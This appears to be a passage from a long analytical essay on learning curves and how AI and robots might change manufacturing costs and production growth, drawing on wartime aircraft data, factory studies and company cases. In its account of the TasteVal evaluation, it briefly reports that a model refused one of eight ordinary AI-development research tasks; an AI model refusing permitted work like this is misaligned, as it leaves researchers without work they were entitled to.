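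Some of the trend may also come from learning elsewhere in the economy. A robot maker's costs fall when motor makers and steelmakers become more efficient. If AI expanded all these industries at once, they would all learn faster, and the robot maker's time trend would speed up too. If only robot production surged, most of its inputs would keep getting cheaper at the old pace. The war should have been a good test of this, because the whole economy expanded together. But when Lafond and colleagues added the growth of total war production to their equations, its effect was inconsistent and rarely significant.

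## Four ways AI could change a learning curve

Besides speeding up the time trend, AI could change the learning curve itself. There are four places where it could do so, which are easiest to see in a longer form of Wright's law:

C = F + a·(kX)^(-b)

As before, a sets the level of the curve and b its slope. F is the cost floor, and k is how much a producer learns from each unit compared with producers today. The plain form of the law has F = 0 and k = 1.

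Take Todd's $100,000 robot and suppose that $5,000 of its cost is a floor, a figure chosen only for illustration. The rest of the cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, counted from today's total. Changing one term at a time gives:

| Change | Cost today | After 5 doublings | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $36,100 | $15,200 | $6,100 |
| Level a halved | $52,500 | $20,600 | $10,100 | $5,500 |
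| Ten times the learning per unit (k = 10) | $50,300 | $19,800 | $9,900 | $5,500 |
| Learning rate of 30% | $100,000 | $21,000 | $7,700 | $5,100 |
| Floor F halved | $97,500 | $33,600 | $12,700 | $3,600 |

At a 20% learning rate, learning ten times as much from each unit (k = 10) has almost the same effect as halving the level. It multiplies the cost above the floor by 10^(-0.322), or 0.48, a one-time fall of 52%. Once either change is complete, cost records can't show which one happened, because a·(kX)^(-b) equals (a·k^(-b))·X^(-b).

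A steeper slope saves nothing at first, but the saving grows with every doubling of cumulative output. Without a floor, cost falls to 2.8% of its initial level after ten doublings at a 30% learning rate, and to 10.7% at a 20% rate. The steeper curve overtakes the tenfold gain in learning after about five and a half doublings, when cumulative output has grown 47-fold. The floor has little effect until late in the expansion, when it becomes the most important factor.

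### A one-time gain from better management

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, before robots can take over manual work. In their scenario, AI systems monitor workers through cameras and microphones, advise each of them in real time and plan the work of whole factories.

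The estimate multiplies three factors. AI advice doubles what the average worker produces, better management triples what the average firm produces, and office workers who move into manual jobs double the manual workforce. The product is 12, rounded to 10.

The first factor comes from studies of how much output differs between workers in the same firm. In one, mostly of manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the average produces 1.2 times as much as the average worker. If output follows a bell curve, a rare worker three standard deviations above the average produces 1.6 times as much, or 1.9 times based on a similar study. The second factor comes from three papers on how much productivity differs between firms, which imply that raising an average firm by two standard deviations would multiply its productivity by between 1.7 and 3.7. The third factor, growth in the workforce, is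 a guess that ranges from no extra workers to twice as many. Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives a gain of about 2.7-fold, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14-fold.

The researcher David Manheim objected to the bell curve because the estimate would be too low if a few workers were many times better than the rest. Todd replied that studies of measured output usually find a bell curve, except in elite knowledge work. Other critics doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, since manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide.

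The first two factors probably also overlap, since good firms are good partly because they employ good workers. Good firms also tend to have better equipment, which advice can't provide. Davidson and Hadshar allowed for this by raising firms by only two standard deviations, compared with three for workers.

Even if the estimate is right, a tenfold rise in output would cut the cost per unit by less than tenfold. Doubling the workforce doubles the wage bill, so only the first two factors, a gain of about sixfold, reduce labour per unit. Direct labour was less than 8% of the cost of the Ju 88 bomber, so cutting it to a sixth would have saved only about 6% of the total. Better management also saves materials and machine time, so the saving would be larger. At the B-17 plant, where Mishina thinks managers did most of the learning, the price also fell much less than the labour per bomber.

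### Learning more from each unit

Davidson expects an AI much more capable than people to learn more from each unit, and he uses ten times as much as an example. That is equivalent to 3.3 doublings of cumulative output. If the AI can find ten times as many lessons in the records of everything already made, unit cost falls by 52% as soon as it has done so. If it can learn only from new units, cost does not fall immediately. But by the time cumulative output has doubled, the factory has 11 times its starting experience instead of twice, and its unit cost is 46% of the starting level instead of 80%.

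The closest measurement for present AI comes from research on AI itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, using eight AI development tasks such as selecting training data. Each participant had 40 hours on one high-end chip and decided what to try and what to conclude, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. The baseline was the best human attempt at each task, from a group of 24 expert researchers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as those experts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), though the model refused one of the eight tasks.

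If a manufacturer with a 20% learning rate learned 2.3 times as much from each unit, its costs would fall once, by 24%. The ends of the range give falls of 4% and 38%.

Experiments in a factory are harder to judge than these AI research tasks, each of which had a clear score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, although a drop measured on four tasks could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest humans first measured how much scores varied from run to run and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while the Anthropic model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In a factory, where parts and machines vary constantly, rarely repeating experiments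 would lead to many useless changes.

The models' low cost may matter more than their skill. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including pay and computing. A factory that could buy about 30 times as much analysis for the same money could investigate faults that nobody has time for now. That would raise k even if the AI were no better than the engineers it worked with.

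AI could also replace some trial production with simulation, which depends on predicting how a trial will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models make such predictions, using 1,173 experiments from their own runs. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Their predictions are improving steadily, but on the current trend they would not close 90% of the gap until about 2030.

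Simulation done before production starts works like B in the Stanford formula, the experience a maker has before building its first unit. If simulation is worth 100 units of experience, the first unit costs 23% of what it otherwise would on an 80% curve. Unit 1,024 costs only 3% less, because 100 extra units make little difference by then. Simulation therefore helps most with new products and short runs, such as warships. Its effect would last only if engineers kept simulating more as production grew, in which case it would act like a higher k.

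### Where a plant keeps what it learns

Car makers already build prototypes to find the main problems before they start regular production. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed nearly 200,000 cars through one assembly plant over a year. The plant had just adopted a redesigned model and a new team system for its workers. It built a few dozen prototypes a week, yet the first cars in regular production still had about 70 defects each. Eight weeks later, new cars had about 20. Over the year, defects fell by about 19% with each doubling of cumulative output, although the plant's equipment hardly changed.

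Seven weeks after the start, the plant added a second shift, whose workers had spent one week watching the first. From the beginning, the second shift made fewer defects than the first shift did at the same time, and over the year its defect rate was 5% to 10% lower. This suggests that the learning was not just in the first shift's skills and knowledge. Absences also had little effect on defects, which rose by only a seventh of a standard deviation when absences rose by one.

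Levitt and colleagues conclude that much of the plant's knowledge was in its tools and procedures. Workers wrote problems on a whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers fixed those that were worth the cost. Each fix then helped whoever worked at that station next. An AI system could read the workers' reports every hour and focus on the fifth of stations that caused more than 80% of the defects.

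Copying an AI system from the first shift to the second would have helped the plant little, because the second shift already shared what the first had learned. Copying could help much more when a firm opens a new plant. In the wartime bomber programmes, about a third of the first plant's savings did not carry over when a second plant opened. AI systems that had run the first plant and recorded every adjustment there could reduce that loss, but they would still need matching tools, because much of a plant's know-how is built into its equipment.

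Copying knowledge does not help when nobody has it yet. The car plant later added two variants of its model, and each began with many defects even though the workers and managers were experienced. The first took four weeks to match the original car. The second still had about 16 defects per car at the end of the year, twice as many as either of the other two, and its launch raised defects on the original car by almost 30%. A robot maker that changed its design every few months would have the same problem, however well its factories shared information.

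AI could also reduce organisational forgetting. Levitt and colleagues estimate that the car plant lost 3% to 7% of its experience each week, much faster than the 4% a month that Benkard found at Lockheed, and defects were about 6% higher on Mondays than on other days. AI systems could avoid losses caused by resignations and weekends off. After ten years of steady output, a plant with no forgetting would have 120 months' worth of experience, compared with 25 at Lockheed's rate of forgetting. On an 80% curve, this would make its hours per unit about 40% lower. But allowing for forgetting barely improved the fit to the car plant's data, so the weekly rate is uncertain. Some of the loss may also come from worn tools and changes in parts, which a perfect memory would not prevent.

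Spillover between firms could also rise. Suppose a firm makes a tenth of an industry's output and, as in memory chips, learns 0.3 times as much from a rival's unit as from one of its own. If it learned equally from both, its experience would be 2.7 times as large and its costs about 27% lower. Plants with one owner could probably come close to this. Competing firms would have to agree to share what their AI systems had learned, which they have good reasons not to do.

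### The argument over the slope

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 forecast, disagreed with Davidson in a public exchange. He expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to need fewer doublings of output to halve a cost, because it would learn faster and need fewer experiments. Davidson answered that learning ten times as much from each unit gives a one-time gain, after which costs fall by the same fraction as before with each doubling. For example, AI would need to make 10 billion robots to reach a cost that humans would reach after making 100 billion.

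Kokotajlo tested this with a thought experiment about ten-year-olds who run a robot company with their parents' money. If less capable producers simply need ten times as many units, the children would eventually make robots as good and as cheap as Tesla's. Davidson conceded that their progress might instead stop at a much higher cost.

Davidson's main objection was that a steeper slope implies an advantage that grows without limit, and he saw no reason why it should. A producer with a 30% learning rate cuts costs as much in ten doublings of cumulative production as a producer with a 20% rate does in about 16, so the slower learner needs 63 times as many units to achieve the same reduction. After twenty doublings, the ratio is about 4,000.

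Kokotajlo replied that extreme ratios are normal when someone gets something right on the first try. Modern engineers can use physics and precise measurements to build, on the first try, a rope bridge that holds a hundred people, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson accepted that the scientific method had produced such gains and that superintelligence might find more, perhaps learning 10,000 times as much per unit as humans do. At a 20% learning rate, that would cut costs by 95%. He thought the gain might come all at once or so gradually that it would look like a steeper curve. Kokotajlo settled on some combination of steeper slopes and several one-time gains.

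The two views are hard to tell apart while AI is improving. If k doubles every time cumulative output doubles, effective experience quadruples, and a 20% learning rate looks like 36%. In the TasteVal tests, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so k might well rise for some time. The extra slope would disappear once k stopped rising, and a curve fitted to the years when k was rising would then predict costs that were much too low.

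In the random-search model of McNerney and colleagues, the learning curve's exponent is 1/(γ·d). Making ten attempts at improvement per unit instead of one lowers the curve without changing its slope. To make a lasting difference, AI would have to change the slope by making components easier to improve (a lower γ) or designing products whose parts depend less on one another (a lower d). Cutting d from 3 to 2, with γ at 1, raises the learning rate from 21% to 29%, but the redesign would have to include the bottleneck components.

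Simplifying a robot in this way may be difficult. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) describes an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney that machines which carry power can't be split into independent parts as easily as chips, which carry information. A machine's parts have to match one another to transfer power well, and one part often has to do several jobs to keep the machine small. Designers also spend much of their effort dealing with unwanted effects such as heat and corrosion. These difficulties apply to a robot's motors, gears and batteries.

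Better understanding could also reduce the number of trials. Basnet and Magee cite evidence that science helps inventors know where to search. They also describe how the Wright brothers saw that a pilot, like a cyclist, has to keep control actively, while many rivals never recognised the problem. In the random-search model, the value of this guidance depends on its reliability. Suppose an AI could rule out bad ideas without testing them, but wrongly passed 1% of them. At first almost every trial would succeed, and cost would fall much faster than a power law allows. As the product got better, good ideas would become so rare that the bad ideas the AI passed would outnumber them. From then on, cost would follow the old slope with k = 100. The curve would stay steeper only if the AI's error rate kept falling as the remaining improvements got rarer.

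This supports Davidson's view of the long run, although the model assumes that new ideas arrive at random. Kokotajlo may still be right about the years that matter most to a forecast, because a very large one-time gain could take many doublings to realize fully.

### Automation and flatter curves

Automation could make the slope flatter. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, reports that work paced by people improves faster than work paced by machines. In aircraft manufacture, where three-quarters of direct labour was assembly and the rest machine work, an 80% curve was common. With an even split the curve was about 85%, and with a quarter assembly it was about 90%. He reasons that "the fewer the people, the less the capacity for learning". A highly automated oil-refining unit whose record he plotted followed a curve of about 90%.

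Suppose that robots replace the assemblers of some product and halve its cost at once, but the learning rate drops from 20% to 10%. The product is cheaper than it would have been with manual assembly until cumulative output has grown about 59-fold. After ten doublings, its cost is 17% of the original, against 11% with manual assembly. A forecaster who takes the learning rate from a labour-intensive industry and adds the savings from automation may therefore be counting some gains twice.

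However, Hirschmann's rule of thumb is for labour hours, and a plant with almost no workers has few hours left to save. His refinery example also shows that machines can improve a good deal. The unit's designers had added safety margins to critical equipment, and engineers raised output by finding and removing other bottlenecks. Progress slowed as fewer bottlenecks remained.

New machines improved faster than old ones. By 1955, companies could build the same kind of refining capacity for about a third of the steel and inflation-adjusted money that the first plant had required in 1942. This is about an 80% learning curve across all the capacity built in between. An automated industry could therefore keep a high learning rate by replacing its equipment often, if it could get new equipment quickly enough.

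The slope may also depend on how many engineers are looking for improvements. Hirschmann describes a new machine that took four weeks to reach its rated capacity. Management would normally have moved the engineers elsewhere at that point, but a consultant noticed that output was still rising along a learning curve and persuaded the firm to keep them. Within four months the machine was producing three times its rated output. Engineers usually leave because their time is expensive, but cheap AI engineers could stay. If machine-paced work improves slowly mainly because few people are looking for improvements, AI could restore much of the slope lost to automation.

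### Plateaus and the cost floor

Both sides of the exchange over superintelligence relied on the idea that human learning can stop. Kokotajlo's example was firewood. He guesses that the labour needed to get it stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, until machines took over logging. Davidson thinks that curves flatten as a product nears the limits of its technology, and that research then has to find a new approach. If AI can find new approaches after humans have run out, it will keep moving down a curve that has flattened for people. Davidson counts this as the same curve with a lower floor, not a steeper one.

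Costs can plateau before they reach a real limit. Hirschmann describes a subcontractor whose costs had stopped falling and whose managers did not believe they could fall further. Its customer, an aircraft company, sent a team to show them how, and costs returned to the expected curve. In a study at Cornell University, two products that seemed to have stopped improving at one firm began improving again after they moved to another. A forecaster who treats the lowest cost so far as the floor will often set the floor too high.

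Materials also set a cost floor. If a robot contains $5,000 worth of metal, magnets and battery cells, faster assembly can't bring its cost below that, but a different design can, as the oil refiners found when they needed only a third of the steel for the same capacity. Lowering the floor makes little difference to the cost of the first million robots. After a millionfold increase in cumulative output, though, halving the $5,000 floor saves about $2,500 per robot, while the 30% learning rate saves about $1,000 and the tenfold gain in learning saves less than $600.

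## What AI and robots have changed in factories so far

Factories were using AI before chatbots appeared, often to inspect parts, predict breakdowns and schedule work. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a large study of American plants, found that AI made them less productive at first. The study added questions about AI to a mandatory US Census Bureau survey, which about 28,500 plants answered for 2021. About 23% of plants used AI in some form, but only about 8% of production relied on it. The survey covered systems that learn from their surroundings, such as cameras that spot defects. It predates the spread of large language models, so the results may not hold for today's AI.

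### A dip and a partial recovery

McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of AI use. Among plants of similar size, industry, equipment and management, those one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.3% lower total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. They also followed about 55,000 firms from 2012, when they assume almost none used AI, to 2017. Firms that adopted more AI did worse relative to their own past, with value added about 1.9% lower for each standard deviation.

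Another of their estimates puts the loss far higher, at 44%. It compares the 12% of plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using it with the rest. The other plants used 0.083 standard deviations more AI, and their value added per worker was about 6% lower. Dividing the productivity gap by the gap in AI use implies that one standard deviation more AI cuts output per worker by 54%. Controlling for capital reduces the loss to 44%. McElheran and colleagues apply this figure only to the roughly 3% of plants where in-house expertise decides whether they adopt AI.

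The estimate is fragile even for those plants, because dividing by 0.083 multiplies any error by 12. If plants with AI expertise were 1% less productive for an unrelated reason, this would appear as a 12% loss from AI. McElheran and colleagues checked for this in two groups where expertise did not lead to more AI use, firms with a single plant and workshops that make small custom batches. Expertise made no significant difference to productivity in either group, as expected if it affects productivity only through AI use. But the margins of error are wide enough to include a gap as large as the full sample's. The losses of 1% to 2% are a better guide to a typical plant, although imprecise measurement of AI use may make them too small.

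Young firms did much better than old ones. McElheran and colleagues' coefficients imply the following effects for each standard deviation of extra AI use:

| Age of firm | Change in value added, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 10 years | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0.0% |

Firms younger than about 13 years gained productivity from the start. A 25-year-old firm, about the average age in the data, lost 2% and then regained 0.3% in four years. At that pace, full recovery would take about 25 years. The two columns measure productivity differently, so the comparison is rough. The growth figures leave out firms that closed before 2021, which probably makes the recovery look better than it was.

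The recovery does not show that AI made the learning curve steeper. Adopting AI disrupts routines, much as a new product model does, and a plant that loses some experience improves unusually fast while regaining it. On an 80% curve, a 2% rise in cost is equivalent to losing the experience gained from about 6% of cumulative output. The plant would recover once it had replaced that experience, with its learning rate unchanged.

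AI may even have weakened how older plants learn. McElheran and colleagues found that in plants at least 25 years old, AI use led managers to drop practices, especially reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers and making sure that everyone knew the production targets. The whiteboard in the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied served a similar purpose. If an AI system replaces such a practice without doing the same job, the plant may learn less from each unit it makes.

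McElheran and colleagues calculate that the lost practices explain about half of the productivity loss at old plants, or 32% out of 68%. But percentage losses compound. A 32% loss leaves 68% of productivity, which must then fall another 53% to reach the 32% left after a 68% loss. Allowing for compounding, the lost practices account for about a third of the total loss. The 32% and 68% estimates come from the same method as the 44% estimate, so they are also uncertain.

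The study also found, again by the less reliable method, that plants were about 40% more productive when other plants in the same firm used more AI. This encouraging result fits the idea that AI can carry know-how from one plant to another, but head offices may also have moved the best work to the unaffected plants.

The estimated loss also varied with the kind of production, and was smaller in plants that run a few products continuously than in the full sample. Custom workshops have little repeated data for a system to learn from. By that reasoning, AI should help chip plants, which process the same design thousands of times, sooner than naval shipyards, which deliver a submarine or two a year.

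Later work still leaves gaps in the evidence on AI in factories. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, use the same 2021 survey and find that large plants with modern digital systems and well-structured production management are more likely to adopt AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) has data up to 2025, but it covers large listed companies in every sector, not just manufacturing. Firms in the early stages of adoption were 1% to 3% less profitable than non-adopters, while firms that had embedded AI deeply were around 6% more profitable. AI use had no significant link to revenue per employee. The study is descriptive, so the higher profits may have paid for the AI instead of resulting from it.

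### Two company cases

Companies report larger gains than these, though usually without a comparison group. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes one example, GE Appliances' Roper plant in Georgia, which makes ovens and cooktops. AI cameras throughout the plant look for mistakes such as a wrong gasket. When a camera finds one, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music to summon help.

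Stopping the line at the first sign of a fault is an old technique from Toyota's factories, where workers raise the alarm. The camera does this without relying on anyone to notice. It saves money by catching the wrong gasket before workers build the rest of the oven around it, which would be a one-time drop in costs, or level shift. The camera could also help the plant learn more from each oven, but only if engineers use the stoppages to find out why people keep picking up the wrong gasket.

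Scimeca reports in *GE leans into Lean manufacturing as its high-tech assembly line strategy* that GE's line for assembling main oven tops once needed 20 operators and now needs five, who mostly load and unload robot cells. GE moved the remaining 15 to other lines. If the line makes as many tops as before, labour per top has fallen by 75%. On an 80% learning curve, that reduction would take 6.2 doublings of cumulative output, or a 74-fold increase.

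This is a level shift, and the cost of an oven will have fallen by much less than 75%, because GE had to buy and maintain the robots and the tops are only one part of the oven. With five people left on the line, further practice can save little labour.

GE also says an AI agent that handles messages to more than 600 suppliers has cut backorders by 25%, as Assembly Magazine reports. A steady flow of parts mattered a good deal at Boeing's wartime plant, but backorders measure delay, so the figure shows neither a level shift nor a slope change in cost.

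Siemens' factory in Erlangen, Germany, employs about 1,000 people making power electronics and automation equipment, and it uses more than 100 AI algorithms. Siemens says productivity there is growing by 7% a year, according to EconoTimes' *Siemens Executive Sees AI Raising Factory Automation to 80%*. This figure alone cannot show whether the learning curve has become steeper, because the learning rate also depends on how fast cumulative output is growing. If cumulative output grows by 25% a year, productivity growth of 7% corresponds to a learning rate of 19%. If it grows by 10% a year, the learning rate is 39%. The 7% figure is also at the bottom of the range of 7% to 9% a year that Siemens board member Cedrik Neike thinks manufacturers need to remain competitive.

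Neike, a Siemens executive, puts factory automation at 30% to 40% today and thinks it could reach 70% to 80%. If those are shares of the work, the manual share would fall from about 65% to 25%. That is a large one-time drop, equal to about four doublings of cumulative output on an 80% learning curve. But this is his expectation, and Siemens sells the equipment that would bring it about.

Siemens' other figures are also projections. It expects that preparing production on a computer model of the factory could cut the engineering effort for a new circuit board by up to 85%. The labour this saves per board depends on the length of the run. Suppose that preparing a new board for production takes 1,000 hours of engineering and building each unit takes six minutes of labour. The 85% cut would then reduce total labour per board by 77% on a run of 1,000 boards, but by only 8% on a run of 100,000.

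### Humanoid robots on car lines

Carmakers are testing robots that could, in principle, do many jobs. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* describes the trials as of August 2026. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a humanoid built by Figure AI moves components from containers into trolleys and pulls the trolleys around. Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, told the New York Times that the robots are "still slower than humans" but improving quickly. Mercedes is testing humanoids from Apptronik for sorting and handling parts, and Hyundai plans to use robots from Boston Dynamics, which it owns, to organise parts for human assemblers.

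These jobs all involve bringing parts to the people who build the car. At Boeing's wartime plant, most of the labour went into assembly, so robots that only move parts may leave most of the labour in place. These robots also compete with simpler machines, such as the autonomous vehicles that already deliver parts to the lines at GE's Roper plant.

Humanoid robots may be worth using even if they are slow, because they can work nights. A $100,000 robot that lasts three years and runs 7,000 hours a year costs about $4.80 an hour before power and repairs. If it moves at half a person's speed, that comes to $9.50 for an hour's worth of human work. Reliability matters more than speed. Supervision adds $20 per hour's worth of human work if a technician who costs $40 an hour has to watch four such robots, but only $4 if the robots need help so rarely that one technician can watch twenty. Carscoops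 reports no failure rates or cycle times for the trials, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, argues that a humanoid robot can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Car factories are already heavily automated, and simpler machines can do many of the repetitive jobs that remain. Renault has a robot without a head, and GM is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs, because its product chief, Sterling Anderson, doubts that legs are useful in a factory.

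The best economic argument for a general-purpose robot is that selling more units of one design moves it further down the learning curve. If customers bought a million robots of one design, cumulative output would be 6.6 doublings beyond that of a specialised machine that sold 10,000. At a 20% learning rate, and if the first units cost the same, the general-purpose robot would end up costing 23% as much as the specialised machine. The advantage shrinks if specialised machines share motors, sensors and software, or if they start out much cheaper because they don't need legs or balance. GM may get most of the gain from a common design by keeping the hands and dropping the legs.

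### Does organisation set the pace?

The evidence so far is consistent with a wider argument about why powerful technology changes the economy slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts transformative technologies such as electricity as "normal". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will.

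Kapoor and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. They think most people either expect superintelligence to remove these obstacles or treat existing institutions as fixed. They want to know which obstacles people could reduce, and how.

The factory data fit this view fairly well. Plants needed extra stock and new robots when they adopted AI, older firms did worst, and most managers who gave a reason for not using AI cited cost or having no use for it. In MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, McElheran says that "AI isn't plug-and-play." Newer AI has not removed the problem in offices. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports that executives, including some at a large Midwestern manufacturer, describe teams of two or three people becoming ten to a hundred times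 more productive. The result was internal conflict instead of a company-wide boom. These are executives' impressions, but they come from 2026, after the models had become far more capable.

Firms may not have to adapt at the speed of their slowest managers. In McElheran and colleagues' data, young firms gained from AI without an initial loss, so an industry could change as new firms replace old ones. Organisations can also change quickly under pressure, as the Calship yard and the busiest wartime aircraft plants did.

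AI might also do the reorganising. In Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, it plans the factory's work and coaches each worker, the tasks that slow adoption today. Evidence about defect-spotting cameras in 2021 cannot rule this out. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts a similar limit on his own argument. He defends the "normal technology" view unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself.

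How far AI can manage a factory depends partly on whether it can handle open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. A factory manager's work includes both kinds of task. Hours per unit are easy to check, but it is much harder to judge how well a manager has worked out why a line keeps stopping or persuaded people to work differently. Getting workers' consent can also be an obstacle. Carscoops reports that Hyundai's workers went on strike over the company's robot maker.

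For the next few years, then, the organisational argument is the better guide to existing factories, though the reply to it is stronger for new firms and in emergencies. Neither argument is enough to determine how fast anyone can build new plants.

Slow adoption can make a one-time gain look like a steeper learning curve, just as steady improvement in the AI itself can. Suppose AI halves a plant's costs once and spreads through an industry over five doublings of cumulative output. The one-time gain then cuts costs by about 13% per doubling, on top of ordinary learning. An industry with a 20% learning rate will appear to have a 30% rate until the last plant has adopted AI, and then the rate will return to 20%. Extrapolating the 30% rate for another ten doublings would predict a cost about a quarter of the true one.

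### How to detect a changed learning rate

To avoid this mistake, researchers would need data on hours or cost by unit number for individual plants making comparable products, before and after adoption. The Census surveys that McElheran and colleagues used record yearly totals, and the GE and Siemens figures are single savings or annual rates, so researchers can't use them to determine whether AI has changed a learning rate.

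Any effect of AI or robots on the learning rate would be hard to detect at a plant that has long made the same product. A plant with five years of steady output behind it needs another five years to double its cumulative output. Raising the learning rate from 20% to 25% would leave its costs only 6% lower at the end of that time than they would otherwise have been. The random shock to solar panel prices in a typical year is more than twice as large.

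New products are much more informative because their cumulative output doubles quickly at first. Researchers could compare two plants launching the same product, one with AI and one without, much as Johnstone compared wartime bomber plants. If AI caused a level shift, the AI plant's learning curve would stay the same percentage below the other plant's at every unit number. If AI instead raised the learning rate from 20% to 25%, the gap would start near zero and reach 23% after four doublings and 48% after ten. If the gap widened for a while and then stayed constant, AI would have produced a one-time gain gradually.

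The comparison should include the plants' records on earlier products, since a well-run plant is more likely to adopt AI and would probably learn faster even without it. It should cover total cost as well as labour hours, because a plant that buys robots or outsources work reduces its own hours but only moves some of the cost elsewhere. Ideally, the plants would expand at different speeds, so that researchers could separate learning from the time trend.

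Manufacturers could do much of this with records they already keep, such as the defect data on individual cars that Levitt and colleagues used.

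## How quickly new factories and parts can be added

A learning curve predicts a product's cost once a certain number have been made, but not when that number will be reached. Before the ten-millionth robot can be made cheaply, firms have to order and build factories, install tools, find parts suppliers and hire staff. Some of this work can overlap, since a firm can train workers while builders put up the roof, but it can't test a machine before it arrives.

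### The American aircraft build-up

The United States made about 3,100 aircraft in 1937, most of them small private planes. Firms assembled each aircraft in place, largely by hand, and a pound of aircraft cost 30 to 40 times as much as a pound of car, according to an article by the structural engineer Brian Potter excerpted in New Savanna's *How the US manufactured 300K airplanes for WWII in five years* (2024). By 1944, the country was building 64 times as much aircraft by weight as in 1939, doubling output every ten months on average.

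By 1940 Britain and France had ordered more than 6,000 aircraft and put $72 million into American factories, which by one estimate gave the American aircraft industry a head start of about a year. In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, 25 times what the country had built in 1939. A hundred days later the government had ordered only 343, because Congress was still debating profit limits and tax rules.

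Firms could not finance such large plants themselves, and banks were reluctant to lend. The government therefore paid for most of them, largely through a new agency called the Defense Plant Corporation, and let companies run them. By the end of the war, the government owned about 90% of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity.

The factory buildings went up quickly, some in as little as 30 days, but producing aircraft took much longer. Most types needed two to three years from the start of design to the fifth aircraft, and nearly all needed more than another year to reach the 500th. On an 80% learning curve, labour per aircraft falls by 77% between the fifth and the 500th, so the steepest part of the curve took more than a year. Nearly every type that the country built in large numbers was in design before June 1940.

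Car makers contributed mainly parts. They built about 56% of the war's 800,000 aircraft engines, but Ford was the only firm from outside the aircraft industry to deliver complete aircraft in large numbers. Converting a car plant also saved less equipment than might be expected. When Ford began making aircraft engines at its Rouge plant, its existing tools met only 10% of the need.

Ford's Willow Run plant eventually built B-24s with very little labour, but it produced almost nothing in its first two years, and at one point the government considered taking it over. EconTalk's *How Did America Build the Arsenal of Democracy?* reports that by the end of the war an American line, presumably this one, was producing a B-24 in less than an hour. That figure is the time between finished bombers, not the labour needed to build each one. By the time the plant was running well, the army wanted the larger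 B-29 instead.

The industry's main shortage was at first factories and machine tools, then materials, and finally workers, even though airframe employment rose from 59,000 to 939,000 in three years. The engineer Eric Mensforth wrote in 1946 that Britain ran short of labour first and then of raw materials. Factory space was never the limit there. In *Airframe Production*, he adds that suppliers could expand output of a material faster than designers could switch to a substitute. He also found that a second firm's early production had to run at least five or six months behind the first firm's.

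Britain had begun planning extra factories in 1935 and 1936, but its modern designs weren't ready. It ordered obsolete aircraft to keep the new capacity in use, and the useful part of the expansion came only when types such as the Hurricane fighter were available. Robot makers might face the same choice between building outdated models and leaving capacity idle if demand jumps before they have settled on a good design.

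### How much a shock speeds up growth

In their April 2026 report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière ask how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots. Their starting point is the growth of recent years:

| Robot type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
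|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

They trust the humanoid figure least, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

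Denain and Rivière then compare how fast production grew before and after six sudden rises in demand. The first three columns of figures below come from their data. The last applies each case's growth after the shock to an industry that starts at 200,000 robots a year:

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio | Robots a year after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 | 4.4 million |
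| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 | 17.9 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 | 1.4 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 | 20.1 million |
| Small attack drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 | 0.5 million |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 | 1.0 million |

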